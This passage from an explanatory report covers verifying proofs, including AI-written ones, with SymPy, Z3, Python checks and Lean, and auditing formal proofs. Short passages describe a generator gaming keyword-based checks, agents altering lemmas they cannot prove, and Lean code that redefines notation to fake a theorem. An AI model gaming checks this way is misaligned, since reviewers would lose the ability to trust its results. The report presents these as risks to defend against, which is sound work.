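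Algebra software can make assumptions that the proof doesn't. SymPy simplifies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1 without recording that the original expression is undefined at x = 1. If a proof wrongly divides by a − b, this kind of cancellation hides the case where the proof fails, a = b. The tester can also introduce an assumption by accident. If they declare x positive, SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x, which is wrong for negative numbers.

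A program may also give a correct answer to a different question. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, built a critic, a model that checks each step of a solution with the help of SymPy and Z3. Z3 is a solver that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold together. Their worked example starts from

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

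and asks the critic to verify that x² < y whenever f(x) < 0. The example shows the factorisation f(x) = (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). Since 3ˣ + 1 is always positive, the critic reasons that f(x) is negative exactly when x² − y + 1 is negative. Z3 confirms that this is impossible if x² ≥ y, and the critic passes the claim as true.

The factorisation has a wrong sign: the last factor should be x² − y − 1. At x = y = 0 the original expression is −2, but the printed product is 2. The claim also fails at this point, where f(x) is negative and x² equals y. Z3 correctly found that the condition it received was impossible, but that condition did not come from the original f. In this system other models relay the critic's requests to the tools, so the sign may have changed at that step, or when the example was prepared. Substituting this one pair of numbers into the original claim would have revealed the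 error.

Other programs don't test any mathematics. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, had language models write small sets of Python checks and revise them until passing the whole set predicted whether an answer was correct. The best set for AIME contest problems contains three checks:

- The final answer must match a reference answer.
- The solution must not state several different final answers.
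- The text must not contain "already tried" five times or the word "try" twelve times.

None of these checks examines a step of the reasoning. The best set for programming tasks includes a check that searches the submitted code for words such as "maybe" and "probably".

Such checks can predict errors well, since a model that keeps writing "already tried" is often stuck. During the search on AIME problems, the best model's checks improved from 38.8 to 80.1 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. When GPT-4.1 used the finished checks on its own drafts, its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3%. But a wrong proof in confident prose would pass the third check, and a generator trained against it could learn to avoid the words without fixing the mathematics. Anyone told that a proof passed a set of Python checks should find out what the checks computed.

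### Steps that resist code

Some proofs show that an object exists without producing it. For example, among any 367 people, two must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. This proof doesn't identify the two people, so a program has no pair to check.

If a proof describes the object it claims exists, a program can test that description. In *ComBench*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, half of which require an explicit object such as a colouring or a tiling. For each problem in that half, they prepared a Python program that checks the object. They also audited whether the program still tested the original claim, and confirmed that it accepted a known correct object. When a proof failed the program despite high marks from a model judge that had read the prose, it had often asserted that the object existed without giving enough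 detail to build it.

A program can easily check only part of the answer to one problem from the 2025 IMO. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, and the same formula gives 32 for a 25 × 25 grid. A program can confirm that a proposed layout for the smaller grid uses 32 tiles and leaves the right squares uncovered, which proves that 32 tiles are enough. Proving that 31 are too few by trying every layout is infeasible, since there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to choose the uncovered squares alone. The known solution instead uses a theorem about increasing and decreasing sequences.

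Claims about limits are difficult to test with code because a program can compute only finitely many terms. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound, but after a million terms it is only about 14.4, and getting past 100 takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms. Someone reading the output would probably conclude that the sum was levelling off.

When a proof misapplies a theorem, tests can even support the mistake. Aletheia's flawed proof 7A, from the First Proof questions, applied a rule about Euler characteristics to infinite complexes. The rule is true for finite complexes, which are the only ones a program can test by counting vertices, edges and faces. Every test would therefore have passed, making the false step look better supported. To find the error, a reader has to check whether the complexes in the proof meet the theorem's conditions.

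### The same verifier with and without code

Code should help a verifier agent most with calculation, which language models can do badly in prose. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to judge two written letters that each had to contain the letter O at least 40 times. A judge without code counted 23 and 20, while a program counted 58 and 60.

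It is less clear whether code makes verdicts on proofs more accurate. There is little controlled evidence, and most of it comes from problems with a known final answer. In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a verifier reads up to 128 solutions to the same problem and picks one, and its score is how often the chosen solution has the right answer. The table shows results from four studies. Their measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

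| Study | Test | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | Judging DeepSeek-V3's solutions to MATH500 problems | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Zhou and Zhang | Judging DeepSeek-V2.5's solutions to the same problems | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *AgentV-RL* | Picking one of 128 solutions, MATH500 | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *AgentV-RL* | Picking one of 128 solutions, Gaokao2023 | 55.1% | 57.4% |
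| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B scoring solutions to MATH problems | 64.2% | 72.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B scoring solutions to MATH problems | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Sorani and colleagues | Agreement with experts on written proofs | 66.2% | 63.3% |

The gains in Zhou and Zhang's study are fairly large, but the version with code also translated each solution into a simple formal language first, so some of the gains may come from that translation.

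*AgentV-RL* gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same verifier with and without Python. The verifier follows a structured procedure for checking a solution forwards and backwards. On MATH500, this procedure alone raised the score from 72.4% to 77.4%, and Python added another 1.6 points. When the verifier had fewer solutions to choose from, Python added as little as 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. The verifier could run Python up to three times per solution, but it didn't run it at all in at least half of the cases where its verdict was wrong.

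Xu and colleagues found that letting an untrained judge run code can make it less accurate. Across five kinds of task, average accuracy fell from 60.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 61.1% to 56.7% for Qwen3-8B, although the larger model improved on mathematics. They then trained judges on the same data with and without code. The judges with code did better on reasoning and following instructions, and slightly worse on chat and safety. These were small models from 2025, and a stronger model may be better at judging when a program would help.

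The π competition comes closest to testing this method on full proofs. Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, graded 137 submissions, all of which had a written proof and most of which also had code. Each model graded once from the submission alone and once with a pipeline that ran the Python scripts, compiled any Lean code, summarised the proof and the code separately, and compared the summaries. Experts had marked each proof as correct, partial or having major issues.

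For written proofs, the pipeline reduced false acceptances from 29 to 20 of the 411 verdicts (counts calculated from the published percentages). Without it, the graders accepted about 12% of the proofs that the experts did not consider correct; with it, they accepted 8%. But false rejections rose from 28.4% to 35.8% of the correct proofs, and agreement with the experts fell for all three models.

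Sorani and colleagues introduced the summaries at the same time and did not test the parts separately, so it is unknown how much of this came from running code. They also gave both versions the same spending limit. The summaries used part of it, so graders with the pipeline had less left for reading the proof.

The pipeline did help with judging the entrants' code. Agreement with the experts rose to 63.3% from 54.2%, which a grader could have matched by answering "partial" every time. The share of verdicts that wrongly accepted the code fell from 23.6% to 11.7%. Some of the agreement with the experts may have arisen because they also consulted the pipeline's summaries and test runs before settling on their verdicts.

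## Proving individual steps in Lean

Code can refute a claim about all whole numbers, but passing many tests doesn't prove the claim. Lean can prove it. The author can state a single doubtful step as a small theorem for Lean to check and leave the rest of the proof in prose.

### Stating a step and proving it

The step needs a formal statement that includes everything it depends on. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, use this example:

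```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
```

The parentheses hold the variables and hypotheses. Here a and b are real numbers, and `ha` and `hb` are the hypotheses that a and b, respectively, are at least 0. The conclusion comes after the colon. A written proof might just cite the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means and leave the reader to notice that a and b can't be negative. The statement is false without the two hypotheses. If a and b are both −1, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

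Now suppose a proof uses the fact that n² + n is even for every natural number n. A complete Lean proof by induction takes a few lines:

```
theorem sq_add_self (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 + n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    have h : (k + 1) ^ 2 + (k + 1) = (k ^ 2 + k) + 2 * (k + 1) := by ring
    rw [h]
    exact dvd_add ih (dvd_mul_right 2 (k + 1))
```

The word `by` introduces tactics, which are commands that reduce a goal (a statement still to be proved) to simpler goals. At first the only goal is 2 ∣ n² + n, where the bar means "divides". The `induction` tactic replaces it with two:

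- 2 ∣ 0² + 0
- 2 ∣ (k + 1)² + (k + 1), given the hypothesis `ih` that 2 ∣ k² + k

The `simp` tactic simplifies the first goal to "2 divides 0" and closes it. For the second, the line that starts with `have` states an equation, which `ring` proves by algebra. Then `rw` uses the equation to rewrite the goal as

2 ∣ (k² + k) + 2(k + 1).

The hypothesis `ih` gives that 2 divides the first bracket, and the other term is a multiple of 2. The library theorem `dvd_add` combines these two facts, and no goals remain.

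*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale et al., 2025) explains that Lean builds a proof term while the tactics run. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5 has the type of natural numbers, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The theorem `dvd_add` works like a function that takes a proof that 2 divides x and a proof that 2 divides y, and returns a proof that 2 divides x + y. The whole proof term consists of nested calls to such functions. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the theorem. If a tactic had given `dvd_add` a proof about the wrong number, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the term. A buggy tactic therefore can't get a false step accepted, though a kernel bug or a wrong statement still could, so Xena recommends tests for AI-written Lean.

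The Lean proof covers every natural number with two cases, while a program that tests n from 0 to 999,999 checks a million cases but no larger n. A program could instead test the two possible remainders when n is divided by 2, but Lean would also check that those two cases are enough.

### Checking every step of a model's solution

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure for model-written solutions to exercises. A language model splits a solution into steps. GPT-4o then writes a Lean statement for each step, with the earlier results as hypotheses and the new claim as the conclusion. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove each statement.

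In one problem, the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The solution replaces the product with 4 × 6 × 1. In the Lean statement of this step, the hypothesis is n ≡ 2 (mod 7) and the conclusion is that the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The prover finds a proof.

Liu and colleagues tested how often the procedure works on 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 contest problems.

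| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o decided that no check was needed | 10,049 | 23.0% |
| Translation into Lean failed | 2,794 | 6.4% |
| Translated and proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| Translated but not proved | 5,792 | 13.3% |

Of the steps that needed a check, Lean confirmed about 74%. The 10,049 steps in the first row have only GPT-4o's judgment behind them.

A rule that rejected any solution with an unproved step would reject most solutions, even correct ones. The prover succeeded on 81% of the translated statements. If that rate applied independently to each step, a correct solution with ten such steps would pass only about 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰). Safe therefore uses a small neural network to turn the sequence of outcomes into a score. It combines this score with one from a process reward model, which is trained to rate the steps of a solution, and uses the result to pick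 the best of five solutions.

The next table shows how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH-500 high-school contest problems and CollegeMath college problems. The third column gives the best result from four existing scoring models, selected separately for each row.

| Test set and solver | One solution | Best existing scorer | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
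| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 85.4% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| CollegeMath, Llama 3.1 | 52.6% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 95.0% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 76.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| CollegeMath, GPT-4o | 73.4% | 74.7% | 74.2% |

Most of the improvement over a single solution is available without Lean. On MATH-500 with GPT-4o, the system scored 78.9% using only the Lean outcomes, the same as a majority vote among the five answers. The tests also used old models and exercises graded on their final answers, so the results don't show how well the method would catch a bad step in a research proof.

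### Why an unproved step may be correct

One failed attempt is weak evidence that a statement can't be proved. DeepSeek-Prover proved 19,361 of 30,809 translated statements with one attempt at each, and 25,417 with 32 attempts at each. The first attempt therefore failed on about 6,000 statements that could be proved.

The translation can also turn a correct step into a false statement. The instructions that Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o include a sample step that correctly derives a = −3 from the requirement that ax + 3 and x − 5 be equal at x = 2. But the sample Lean translation has the hypothesis x = 3, which gives a = −5/3, so no prover could prove that a = −3.

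Mistranslation can also make a successful proof irrelevant. One problem concerns the six-digit number 21420N, where N is the last digit. Its value is 214,200 + N, but the Lean statement uses 21,420 + N. Lean proved that the latter is divisible by 3 under the stated conditions, which doesn't establish the step. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the Lean statements with the steps, it rated 18.6% of the pairs a poor match.

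With this much noise, failure to prove a step is only weak evidence of an error. About 40% of the unproved steps came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 57% of the proved ones.

To show that a step is false, someone has to find a counterexample or prove the opposite. An unfinished proof can help find a counterexample. Suppose an author wrongly claims that 4 divides n² + n for every n. The same induction works for n = 0 and then gets stuck on the goal 4 ∣ 2(k + 1). That goal is false for k = 0, which gives the counterexample n = 1, since 1² + 1 = 2 is not divisible by 4. But a formal refutation applies only to the formal statement, so someone could refute the mistranslated claim about a in Lean even though the written step is correct.

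### Formal languages closer to prose

Lean requires a reason for every inference, but some systems relax this requirement to make translation easier. Zhou and Zhang first had a language model translate whole solutions into Coq, another proof assistant, and fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. Their system, MATH-VF, instead uses SimpleMath, a language that extends first-order logic with notation closer to a textbook's. It could translate and verify over 90% of the statements in model-written solutions to MATH500 problems.

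The difference arises mainly because SimpleMath allows gaps. Each line is a fact, an assumption, a definition, a theorem or a conclusion, and the translation records which earlier lines each conclusion uses. The critic model then judges, with help from SymPy and Z3, whether the conclusion follows. It receives only the lines used, rarely more than four. For a solution with 30 conclusions, it therefore reads at most about 120 statements, compared with 465 (1 + 2 + … + 30) if it were given everything up to each conclusion.

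On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in step-by-step solutions, MATH-VF had an average F1 score of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for a large model trained for that task. It did slightly better than that model on OlympiadBench, one of the two harder parts (76.1 against 74.3). Its criticisms also helped DeepSeek-V3 revise its solutions to MATH500 problems. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.4% with the criticisms, and to 90.1% when the model revised without them. But a language model still gives the verdict and no kernel checks it, which is how the factorisation with the wrong sign was accepted in the paper's own example.

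*Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the input readable but uses a program to check it. The prover accepts a restricted form of mathematical English written in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. One example proves that the sum of 2k + 3 for k from 0 to n − 1 equals (n + 1)² − 1. In three sentences, the proof states that the sum equals n² + 2n, that (n + 1)² − 1 also equals n² + 2n, and that the two are therefore equal. A solver tries to prove each sentence using a library of rules and limited computation. If it fails, the error message identifies the part of the proof that caused the failure.

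Visored also checks that expressions are well defined, so it rejects 1/x until the proof has established that x is not 0. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 and requires x ≠ 0 only for theorems that need it, so a Lean statement can contain a division by zero without causing an error.

Zhai and colleagues tested Visored on 244 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of contest and textbook mathematics. Claude wrote the proofs and revised them in response to error messages, and 222 passed. The team added missing rules during the test and set no limit on retries, so the 91% pass rate shows what the language can express and doesn't predict success on new problems. Zhai and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 22 failures to gaps in the prover, which lacked, for example, the general inequality between arithmetic and geometric means and the rule that the tangent is the sine divided by the cosine. These failures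 are further evidence that a claim may be true even if the prover can't prove it.

Visored can translate an accepted proof into Lean, but its verdict doesn't depend on the translation, and only 32 of the 244 problems produced non-trivial Lean. At least 190 of the accepted proofs therefore rely on Visored's solver and rules alone. The Lean files have a median of about 250 times as many lines as the input, and in the worst case six lines became 148,889. Visored simplifies an expression in one pass, but Lean has no equivalent tool, so the file has to spell out every small rewrite. The team spent months on this translation before abandoning the prototype for a successor.

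### Formalising only the riskiest steps

A partial formalisation proves selected lemmas in Lean and leaves the rest of the argument in prose. Its value depends on which steps remain outside. Suppose ten steps are unformalised and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Suppose a proof has ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is about 18%, and proving five of the steps in Lean would roughly halve it, to just under 10%. In practice the risk is rarely so even. If two of the steps each have a 7% chance of error and the other eight have 0.75% each, the average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one error is about 19%. Proving the two risky steps in Lean cuts it to about 6%, whereas proving two of the safer ones leaves it at about 17%.

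Nobody knows these percentages for a real proof, but a step deserves attention if a verifier agent got stuck on it, if many later steps depend on it, or if the author skips over it with a phrase such as "by standard arguments". The First Proof referees repeatedly complained about such omissions.

The chosen lemmas may rest on theorems that nobody has formalised. The author can assume these theorems instead of proving them in Lean, which can save a lot of work. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The new argument is short but depends on class field theory, an advanced part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, reports that a version assuming two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines of Lean, compared with 1.2 million for the version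 that assumed nothing. A reader who trusts those two established results could therefore check the new argument with less than 3% of the code.

Every such assumption has to appear on a list, with its exact wording. In Lean it can be a hypothesis of the theorem, a declared axiom, or a lemma whose proof is the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. The wording matters because Lean doesn't check whether an assumption is true. If an author assumes that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n², Lean will accept a proof that √4 is not a fraction.

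Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers formalised by AI, lists the large cited theorems its proofs rely on, which it calls "megatheorems". It warns that people still need to check how these are formulated. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes a safeguard for lemmas. An AI agent maps how the statements depend on one another, and the most important ones are written in Lean and frozen so that other agents can't change a lemma they are struggling to prove.

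Wherever the prose uses a formal lemma, a reviewer also has to confirm that it establishes every hypothesis of the lemma and uses no more than its conclusion. Aletheia's flawed proof 7A, for example, used a rule about Euler characteristics outside its range. If Aletheia had proved the rule in Lean for finite complexes, where it is true, and then applied it in prose to the infinite ones, Lean would have accepted the lemma and the proof would still have been wrong. Formalising the application too would have left the goal "this complex is finite", which nobody could have proved.

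Taylor uses Lean in two ways. A model can write all the code with little human input, which is a quick way to find out whether a theorem is correct. Alternatively, a person guides the definitions and statements while the model fills in the proofs. Taylor prefers this second approach for exploring how a large argument fits together. After a few hours of Lean classes, Taylor could check that the formal statements were the intended ones.

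### What now limits the method

Writing Lean code used to be the main obstacle. Taylor recalls that formalising a paper with a model in February 2026 was hard and produced very poor code. By October, Armstrong and collaborators had formalised several research papers in two or three weeks. A 145-page paper took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of code, or nearly 1,900 lines a page. A well-known theorem on the equations of fluid flow took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines, and another paper needed more than a million lines. Armstrong pays for $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and runs up to 12 agents at once on a server. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models correct the rest.

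Armstrong's experience may not apply to every field. Liehr and colleagues offer prompts for formalising any paper under 150 pages, if everything it relies on is in the paper or in Mathlib. Mathlib covers most undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and only selected research topics. Outside those areas, even a short lemma may need many new definitions. A small group can sometimes fill such a gap. David Muñoz-Lahoz, one of Taylor's collaborators, put the core theory of Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, into a reusable library within two months.

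Very large formal proofs are slow to check and hard to read. According to Asher, compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine, and checking it with a separate tool takes another 15 hours. Few people could read that much code, though they don't need to if the theorem statement and definitions are right. A small lemma about existing Mathlib objects avoids most of these problems, which is a good reason to formalise one step when formalising the whole proof would be too much work.

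### The dispute over mass formalisation

If every formal proof has to rebuild the theory beneath it, formalising that theory once would reduce the work of later checks. Asher argues for doing this now and supports the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a coordinated project to formalise all known mathematics. Lichtman estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines, roughly 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. Asher expects machines to produce more mathematics than people can read, and argues that machines can build only on what has been formalised.

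Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, want the same result but oppose rushing to get it. They argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again, so they discarded it and wrote their own, also with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's Fermat proof to have little lasting value either, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They fear that a rushed library would waste money and discourage better work, and call a poor formalisation of existing results "worse than no formalization at all".

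That judgment is about known results. For a new proof, readers may mainly need to know whether it is correct, and Avigad and colleagues accept that ugly code can establish this. OpenAI's written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up was mostly incomprehensible, but its Lean version left little doubt that the result was right. Someone who wants to check one lemma can likewise use disposable code. Liehr and colleagues make the same distinction between a one-off check, where the code only has to compile and prove the right theorem, and a library that other people will build on.

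The two camps also agree on more than their titles suggest. Asher concedes that the Fermat proof would be hard to build on, and wants a single public library that defines each concept once. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso's (2026) review of the essay, lists the essay's standards for such a library, which include relying on human-managed libraries such as Mathlib, avoiding duplication and reviewing additions in public. Alonso adds that the essay's authors think most of mathematics could be formalised within three years. The camps still disagree mainly about whether poor code can go in now and be fixed later. Avigad and colleagues think it can't, and their case is strongest for definitions, because a mistake in a shared definition affects every theorem that uses it.

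Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, similarly recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the building of reusable libraries. Tau Ceti, an open library incubated by two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, is an attempt at a compromise in which AI writes all the code and people direct the project.

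On November 4, the company Axiom released a formalisation of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes some 16 million lines of code, designed for reuse, with tags that link each formal statement to the original text. By Avigad and colleagues' standard, the formalisation's value will depend on whether mathematicians build on it.

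## Auditing a Lean proof before relying on it

Even if nobody ever builds on a formal proof, someone has to confirm that it proves what its author claims. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of the results in its October release, but the three papers it withdrew had none. In November, Kevin Buzzard pointed out on Xena that for many of the 290, nobody had yet run the tests that would justify relying on them, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

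The tests answer four questions, which apply to any Lean code and especially to code from an AI system:

1. Does the Lean statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a reader.

### Does the Lean statement match the written one?

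Before examining the proof, an auditor finds the main theorem in the code and compares its statement, including every definition it uses, with the one in the paper. Lean can't make this comparison because it has no record of what the author meant.

Small values are a good first test. Buzzard's two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem fails as soon as someone sets a, b and c to 0. Names are no guide at all. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. It is also possible to mistake a statement for a proof. This line compiles without complaint:

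```
def MyTheorem : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

It gives a name to a false statement and proves nothing.

The reading is short if Mathlib already contains the statement, because its maintainers have checked the statements of several famous theorems and conjectures. Otherwise it can be very long. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the groups from which every finite group is built. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from the Tau Ceti library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

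In Buzzard's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. This argument is good, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would become easier to prove, and only a reader would notice the mistake.

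For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results (13%), the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published some formalisations before they were finished. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but anyone who wants to use the full conjecture still has to rely on the written proof.

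Authors can also overstate what their own code proves. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, used Buzzard's questions to audit the 26 Lean files behind its pages. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file. But when agents compared the pages with the code, they found thirteen statements that claimed more than the files prove.

Even if the two statements match perfectly, the written proof may still be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines this separate problem.

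### Testing statements automatically

Experts cannot read every statement in a large library. Mei and Douglas (2026, *Beyond LLM Judge*) faced this problem while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference with 8,833 numbered equations, into Lean. They combined four checks, and a statement passes only if none of them flags a problem.

In a direct reading, GPT-5.5 compares the English and Lean statements and judges whether they match. In back-translation, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives only the Lean statement and its definitions and translates them into English, and GPT-5.5 compares the translation with the original English. Gemini doesn't receive the comments in the code, because they may describe what the author intended rather than the code's actual meaning. For the formula Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), the back-translation includes the condition that s is not an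 integer, so GPT-5.5 can confirm that the Lean statement keeps it.

The numerical check turns the Lean statement into a Python calculation, picks points at which the formula should hold, and compares the two sides.

The last check looks for vacuous theorems, which are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. A small example is:

```
theorem empty_claim (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
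  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The hypothesis `h` requires a natural number below 0. No such number exists, so the proof derives a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on the conclusion, n = n + 1. Mei and Douglas's program checks for this by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

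Mei and Douglas tested the combination on three sets of statements with known labels. One came from their own library and included planted errors. The other two contained undergraduate and graduate problems. The table shows the combined results for all three sets.

| Method | Wrong statements accepted (of 599) | Correct statements flagged (of 590) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading by Claude Opus 4.6 | 140 (23.4%) | 31 (5.3%) |
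| One reading by GPT-5.5 | 64 (10.7%) | 73 (12.4%) |
| LeanScorer, which has GPT-5.5 judge each part of a statement | 34 (5.7%) | 221 (37.5%) |
| Mei and Douglas's four checks | 22 (3.7%) | 200 (33.9%) |

The four checks had the fewest false acceptances, but they flagged a third of the correct statements. This is partly because the combination includes a reading by GPT-5.5 and lets three other checks object, so it was bound to be stricter than one reading. The comparison with LeanScorer is more informative, because the four checks made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Mei and Douglas accept the false alarms because an AI auditor can clear the simple ones and leave the hard cases to a person.

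The two checks by language models found most of the defects and also raised most of the false alarms. Mei and Douglas ran all four checks on 617 statements from six research formalisation projects, and experts reviewed the flags. The experts found 205 defects among the 367 statements the models flagged, or about one for every three of the 617 statements, and dismissed 143 of the models' flags as false alarms.

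The numerical check flags far fewer statements because it needs something it can compute, but its flags are usually right. Among the graduate problems it flagged 41 statements that the data set's creators had labelled correct, and all 41 turned out to have real defects. Most of these were errors in the English original. One problem claimed that for every suitable function f there is a constant C that makes a certain bound hold for every whole number m and every point z in the unit disc. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the bound becomes

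|z| ≤ C|z|².

This requires C to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no constant works. The models were looking for differences between this false claim and its Lean version, but the translation was faithful.

More than half of the vacuity check's 39 flags on outside data sets were false alarms, but in Mei and Douglas's own library it caught an error that every other method missed. The reference describes the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, in one quarter of the complex plane, listed by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros by increasing real part. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0 and so none can come first. The proof compiled even though the theorem's assumption could never be met.

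Once Lean has proved the formal statement, testing it numerically adds little. An auditor learns more by testing the written statement, because if a test finds a counterexample, Lean must have proved a different theorem.

Except for the two mechanical checks, this stage is prose review of a statement instead of a proof. As with proofs, readers accept some wrong statements and reject some correct ones, and they can share blind spots. For example, GPT-5.5 gave the verdict in both the direct reading and the back-translation. But there is usually much less to read. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the statement fits on one.

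### Does the code compile?

The auditor next runs `lake build`, Lean's command for compiling a project, and looks for errors. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles, including deleting files, so AI-written code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the computer. Buzzard took this precaution with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

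A failed build doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. The computer may have run out of memory, as Buzzard's did, or the project may need a different version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling under later releases because Lean's tactics and library had changed. The site's agents repaired both without changing any theorem statements. The Lean community asks authors to publish a whole project rather than a single file, because a project records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs.

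A project can also build successfully without a complete proof of its main theorem. Lean compiles only the files that the project's settings include, so the auditor should confirm that the file with the main theorem is among them. The build still succeeds, with only a warning, if a proof contains the placeholder `sorry`.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

Unfinished proofs and added assumptions are easy to find. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, whether directly or through a chain of lemmas. A complete proof should show nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

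- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets related objects count as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 represent the same fraction.

If `sorryAx` appears on the theorem's list of axioms, some part of the proof is missing, possibly in a lemma far from the main theorem. Lean's editor puts two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof, but the marks appear even if the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma.

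Any other name on the list needs an explanation. If an author declared the false divisibility rule from the √4 proof as an axiom, its name would appear on the list. But if the author made the rule a hypothesis of the theorem, the list would contain only standard axioms, and the auditor would have to spot the assumption while reading the statement.

Changed definitions are harder to detect. Lean's syntax is so flexible that a file can change what numbers or operations mean. Suppose a project redefined aⁿ to equal 1 for all a and n. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem would look the same, but it would mean only that 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

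A program called comparator guards against this. The auditor writes a short "challenge" file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and imports only trusted libraries. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data, so that none of the author's code runs during the remaining steps. It confirms that:

- the theorem and every definition used in its statement are the same as in the challenge file,
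- the proof uses only permitted axioms,
- the kernel accepts the exported proof.

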